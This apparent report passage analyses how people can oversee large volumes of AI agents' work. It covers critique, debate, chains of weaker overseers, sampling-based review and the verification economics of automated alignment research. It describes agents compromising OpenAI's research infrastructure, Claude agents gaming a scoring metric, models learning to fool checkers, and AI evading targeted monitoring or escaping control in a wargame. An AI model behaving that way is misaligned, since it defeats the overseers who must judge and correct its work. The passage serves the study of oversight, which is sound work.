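His NeurIPS figures can illustrate the difference. Ten researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year can write about 20 papers in total. If AI wrote the papers and the researchers only reviewed them, at 12 hours per paper, they could judge about 1,670 a year. This is more than 80 times as many, because judging a paper is easier than writing one. But if the AI wrote 5,000 papers a year, two thirds would go unread.

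Most of the record from 2025 and 2026 concerns reviewers' time. curl's maintainers could usually tell a real flaw from an invented one, though this sometimes took days. When the reports improved, the maintainers' workload went up because they had to fix each flaw they confirmed. Even a perfect detector of false reports would have left them that work.

A laboratory would have the same difficulty with correct research, because more correct results mean more decisions to make. If an agent correctly reports that a new training method works, someone still has to decide whether to use scarce computing power on a larger trial, whether the method conflicts with others, and how it affects safety.

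There is less evidence that reviewers lacked the skill to judge the work, and it mostly concerns research papers. Conference reviewers missed planted errors and invented references, and experts found many of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers hard to read. Even there, lack of skill is hard to distinguish from lack of time, since a mathematician might understand one of those papers after a month's study but can't study each for a month. Researchers on scalable oversight most fear work that even the best human experts could never judge, and none of these cases involved such work.

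### Critique and debate

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrates the simplest form of AI assistance with a second AI system that points out possible bugs in a program. A person can confirm or dismiss each one more easily than they could have found it.

Suppose reading a 2,000-line program carefully takes ten hours. An AI critic marks five places, one of which contains the only serious fault, and checking each takes 12 minutes. The reviewer finds the fault within an hour. If the critic marks 50 places, checking them all takes ten hours and saves no time. If it marks none, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the program is sound and has to decide how far to trust the critic.

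In an early OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people who had a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. This surprised him, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He suggested that the judges may not have been very careful. The researchers also compared the flaws the model could recognise with those it pointed out when asked for criticism. The gap was small, but it didn't shrink as models grew.

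By 2026, AI critics could do much more, and the Linux kernel's AI reviewer found many bugs that people had missed. But AI reviewers also made many unhelpful comments that people had to sort through.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose one system defends its answer with a 200-step argument, and step 137 is wrong. The judge may not have time to check all 200 steps. But the opponent has a reason to find the faulty step and explain the error, so the judge needs to examine only that step.

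Debate between AI systems depends on a judge who can understand the disputed step and an opponent who wants to expose it. The two systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, or one side might be easier to argue for whether or not it is true. When both systems agree that the work is correct, a debate about its correctness doesn't help the judge decide what to do with it.

### When the overseer is weaker

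Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between an overseer and its opponent. They had AI models play four games in which the overseer tries to stop or catch the opponent, and rated the players in each game on the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, an overseer rated D points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), which is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind.

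The study took each model's general ability from a public ranking of chatbots and distinguished it from the model's rating in a particular game. In debate, greater general ability helped judges but gave debaters little advantage. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, it helped the attacker more than the inspector. More capable attackers more often wrote code that worked, but they were no better at disguising it.

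The team then considered a chain of overseers. People use a weak model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Adding more steps doesn't always help, as a numerical example with one of the team's settings shows. The final system is 500 points more capable in general than the first overseer, and the overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable. Overseeing the final system directly therefore leaves a net disadvantage of 300 points and a 15% chance of success. With two steps, the disadvantage is only 50 points each time, so the overseer wins each step 43% of the time and both steps 18% of the time. With three steps, it wins each one 55% of the time, but all three only 16% of the time.

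Engels and colleagues estimated the success of such chains when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer tries to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

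Debate scores far higher than the other methods, but its judge chooses between two sides, so guessing would be right half the time. The figure for backdoor code looks like an extrapolation, since even the strongest attackers won little more than half of the games played against the weakest inspectors. The malicious code was also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. All the overseers were AI models from 2025 or earlier, so the estimates don't show how well a person with today's tools would do. They are still a reason to test each method separately, because a gap in ability hurts some kinds of oversight much more than others.

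In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several weaker overseers together kept a stronger, deliberately hostile coding agent's misbehaviour rate to 9.7%, against a target of 10%. However, the method's guarantee assumes that someone learns the true harm after each step.

### Reading 500 outputs out of 10,000

Reviewers can also save time by reading only a sample of the work, which is tempting when nearly all of it is good. Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 code changes in a month, ten of them seriously bad. Reviewers read 500 changes at random (5%) and spot 70% of the bad ones they read.

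Suppose reviewers read 500 of 10,000 changes, ten of which are bad, and spot 70% of the bad changes they read. Their chance of catching any particular bad change is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%, and their chance of catching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.965^10, or about 30%. Even if they spotted every bad change they read, that chance would rise only to 40%. To reach 95% at their present skill, they would have to read about 3,700 changes.

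Choosing more carefully which changes to read helps far more. A tool could rank the changes by risk, for instance by whether they affect passwords or whether an AI reviewer flags them as questionable, and people could read the top 500.

| What reviewers read | Share of the bad changes it contains | Bad changes caught, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 5% | 0.35 | 30% |
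| 500 chosen by a weak tool | 20% | 1.4 | 78% |
| 500 chosen by a good tool | 50% | 3.5 | 99% |
| All 10,000 | 100% | 7 | Almost 100% |

99% is good enough if the company only wants to learn whether its agents sometimes do something dangerous, since one example shows that they do, and the company can then stop them and search for similar cases. If a single bad change could cause a disaster, the good tool is inadequate, because six or seven of the ten still get through, whereas reading everything would let three through.

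The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If all ten changes contain the same unfamiliar fault, and there is a 30% chance that the reviewers lack the skill to recognise it, their chance of catching it in even one of them cannot exceed 70%, however long they spend reading.

Targeting can also fail if the agents come to avoid whatever the tool looks for. All ten bad changes might then lie outside the top 500, and the reviewers would find none. Keeping 100 of the 500 readings for a random sample of the remaining changes would give about a 7% chance of catching one. That is low for a single month, but the chance grows with repeated sampling. If reviewers instead read 500 changes at random every month, they would have a 76% chance of catching at least one bad change within four months, provided the rate of bad changes stays the same. Random samples also give an unbiased estimate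 of how common a frequent fault is, which targeted selection can't do on its own.

### What a laboratory controls

A laboratory has several advantages over an open source project. It can require evidence with every piece of work, such as tests, records of each experiment and a short explanation, without worrying about putting off volunteers. It can keep a record of everything an agent did and check it later. It can also train its model on reviewers' verdicts, so that one rejection may prevent many similar mistakes, whereas the strangers who submitted work to curl learned nothing from each other's rejections.

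On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained its AI agents after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The affected research used 59% less computing power on Astra in the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Limiting one source of AI output may therefore do little to reduce the total that people have to oversee.

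A model trained on a checker's verdicts may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the work well. Suppose an untrained model produces 60 good outputs and 40 bad ones, and the checker catches 36 of the bad ones. If training teaches the model to produce only the kinds of output that passed, about 6% of its work (4 of 64) will be bad instead of 40%. But the remaining bad outputs will all be of kinds the checker can't detect, so it will report no problems. Rewording a pull request until an AI reviewer passes it exploits the same weakness, and training can do this across millions of attempts.

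In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, scoring AI agents' work with a single number made progress easy to judge but also gave the agents something to exploit. The task was to improve how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Each method's score was how much of the gap it closed between the strong model's performance and what it would achieve if trained with correct answers. Human researchers closed 23% of the gap and nine Claude agents closed 97%, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a website that reported the results. The agents also tried to game the measure in four ways, for example by fitting their methods to patterns in the test that would not carry over to other problems.

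### Who checks the work at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. At the August ratio, a researcher who spends two hours a day checking agents' work has about five minutes for each hour of it.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It does not say who reads the code that agents write, or how much of it anyone reads. The statement therefore leaves open how carefully people examine the work behind those decisions.

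People also step in while the agents are working. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the success rates depend on AI assessments of the agents' work.

The agents also freed up time for some experts. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. If experts spend that time reviewing, review capacity grows along with output, though OpenAI says the team that stopped put its effort into other system improvements.

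OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. Its figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

An agent's value depends on how long its work takes to review. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to tell whether it did. Each success then requires about 65 minutes of review on average, much less than three hours. If review took as long as doing the task, each success would require about six and a half hours, and people would do better to work without the agent.

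Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If each review takes 30 minutes, reviewers spend 38 minutes per success on monitoring and two hours per success on the code. A company that knows such rates can direct its reviewers to the work most likely to be wrong, but open source projects can rarely do this with work from strangers.

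### Research that is hard to judge

AI companies hope to use AI for alignment research as well, so that safety research keeps up with work on more powerful systems. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asks whether people could judge the results. An AI system might tell evaluators what they want to hear, cheat on the test, or produce work they don't know how to evaluate. It can do any of these without a hidden plan to deceive anyone.

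Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. An employer might be able to catch an employee's honest mistakes in code but not bugs the employee deliberately hides, so the employer also needs some reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any. Open source projects do something similar when they require a trusted member to vouch for a newcomer.

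One way to evaluate the process behind AI output is to test how a model's behaviour carries over to harder work. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it does well on moderately difficult ones that they can still grade. If it does, they have some evidence about how it will handle problems they can't grade. A model that deliberately misleads its testers would defeat this method, so Carlsmith also wants tools for examining what happens inside the model.

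Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. People judge some work by whether a number goes up. In ordinary science and mathematics, they rely on experiments, predictions and proofs, and have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can mostly only think about the argument, and they often still disagree. Alignment research includes all three kinds. He would automate the experimental part first and use it to test and improve methods for judging the conceptual part.

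Anthropic tried something close to his first step in a study published in August 2026. AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model. The researchers scored the results on safety tests, then checked the best method by separately auditing the model's behaviour in long conversations and by trying the method on a model 4.5 times as large. The method still worked in both checks, and it outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Adding tests that the agents were not working towards is a sensible defence against gaming, though it can only find failures that those tests measure.

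Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), are more pessimistic. They argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even without deliberately sabotaging the research. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to measure substitutes such as honesty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it is also hard to check whether researchers have chosen the right substitute.

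The record of open source gives the least reassurance about reviewing arguments that an AI system is safe. Sooner or later, a test case that reproduces the bug, a user's complaint or an attack shows whether a reported bug was real. But if reviewers all share the same wrong idea of what makes an AI system safe, more reviewers or more time won't correct it. Carlsmith agrees that the stakes are different. A company can try again when a bad result makes a training run fail, but it may not be able to after relying on a flawed argument for safety.

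He also suggests that automated research could continue while people evaluate it, with people intervening only when they find a problem. This keeps slow reviews from delaying the work. The approach is reasonable for experiments the company can undo, but the company has to clear the backlog of reviews before it acts on the results in a way it can't reverse.

### When skipping the check pays

Whether a company waits for its reviewers depends partly on money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify widens. They argue that early AI products succeeded where users could judge a result in seconds, as with a picture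 or a short piece of code.

Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A made-up example shows why a company might sell such work anyway. An AI-written product is worth $100 to the company and would cost $150 to check. One unchecked product in a hundred causes $20,000 of damage, of which the company has to pay only $2,000. If it skips the check, the company gains an average of $80 per product after paying $20 in damages, but society as a whole loses $100 because the average damage is $200. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would not sell the product, checked or unchecked. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear such costs, and public investment in verification tools.

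The paper presents a theoretical model, and the record supports some parts of it better than others. Bug reports and papers that took little effort to produce did shift work from senders to reviewers. But the effort needed for verification fell quickly in some areas. Proof checkers cut the time needed to confirm some very long mathematical proofs to hours, and test cases that reproduce a bug made many reports quicker to confirm. The model fits best where reviewers still have to judge whether a contribution is useful, safe or worth maintaining.

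Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI can give people false confidence if the systems share blind spots. Companies can measure how much an AI reviewer's mistakes overlap with human reviewers' by planting known faults and counting how many both miss.

Automation may also reduce the future supply of reviewers. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work themselves, so companies that give all of it to AI train fewer reviewers. Open source projects run a similar risk when they turn beginners away. A company saves on junior staff's wages immediately, but may not notice the shortage until its experienced reviewers leave.
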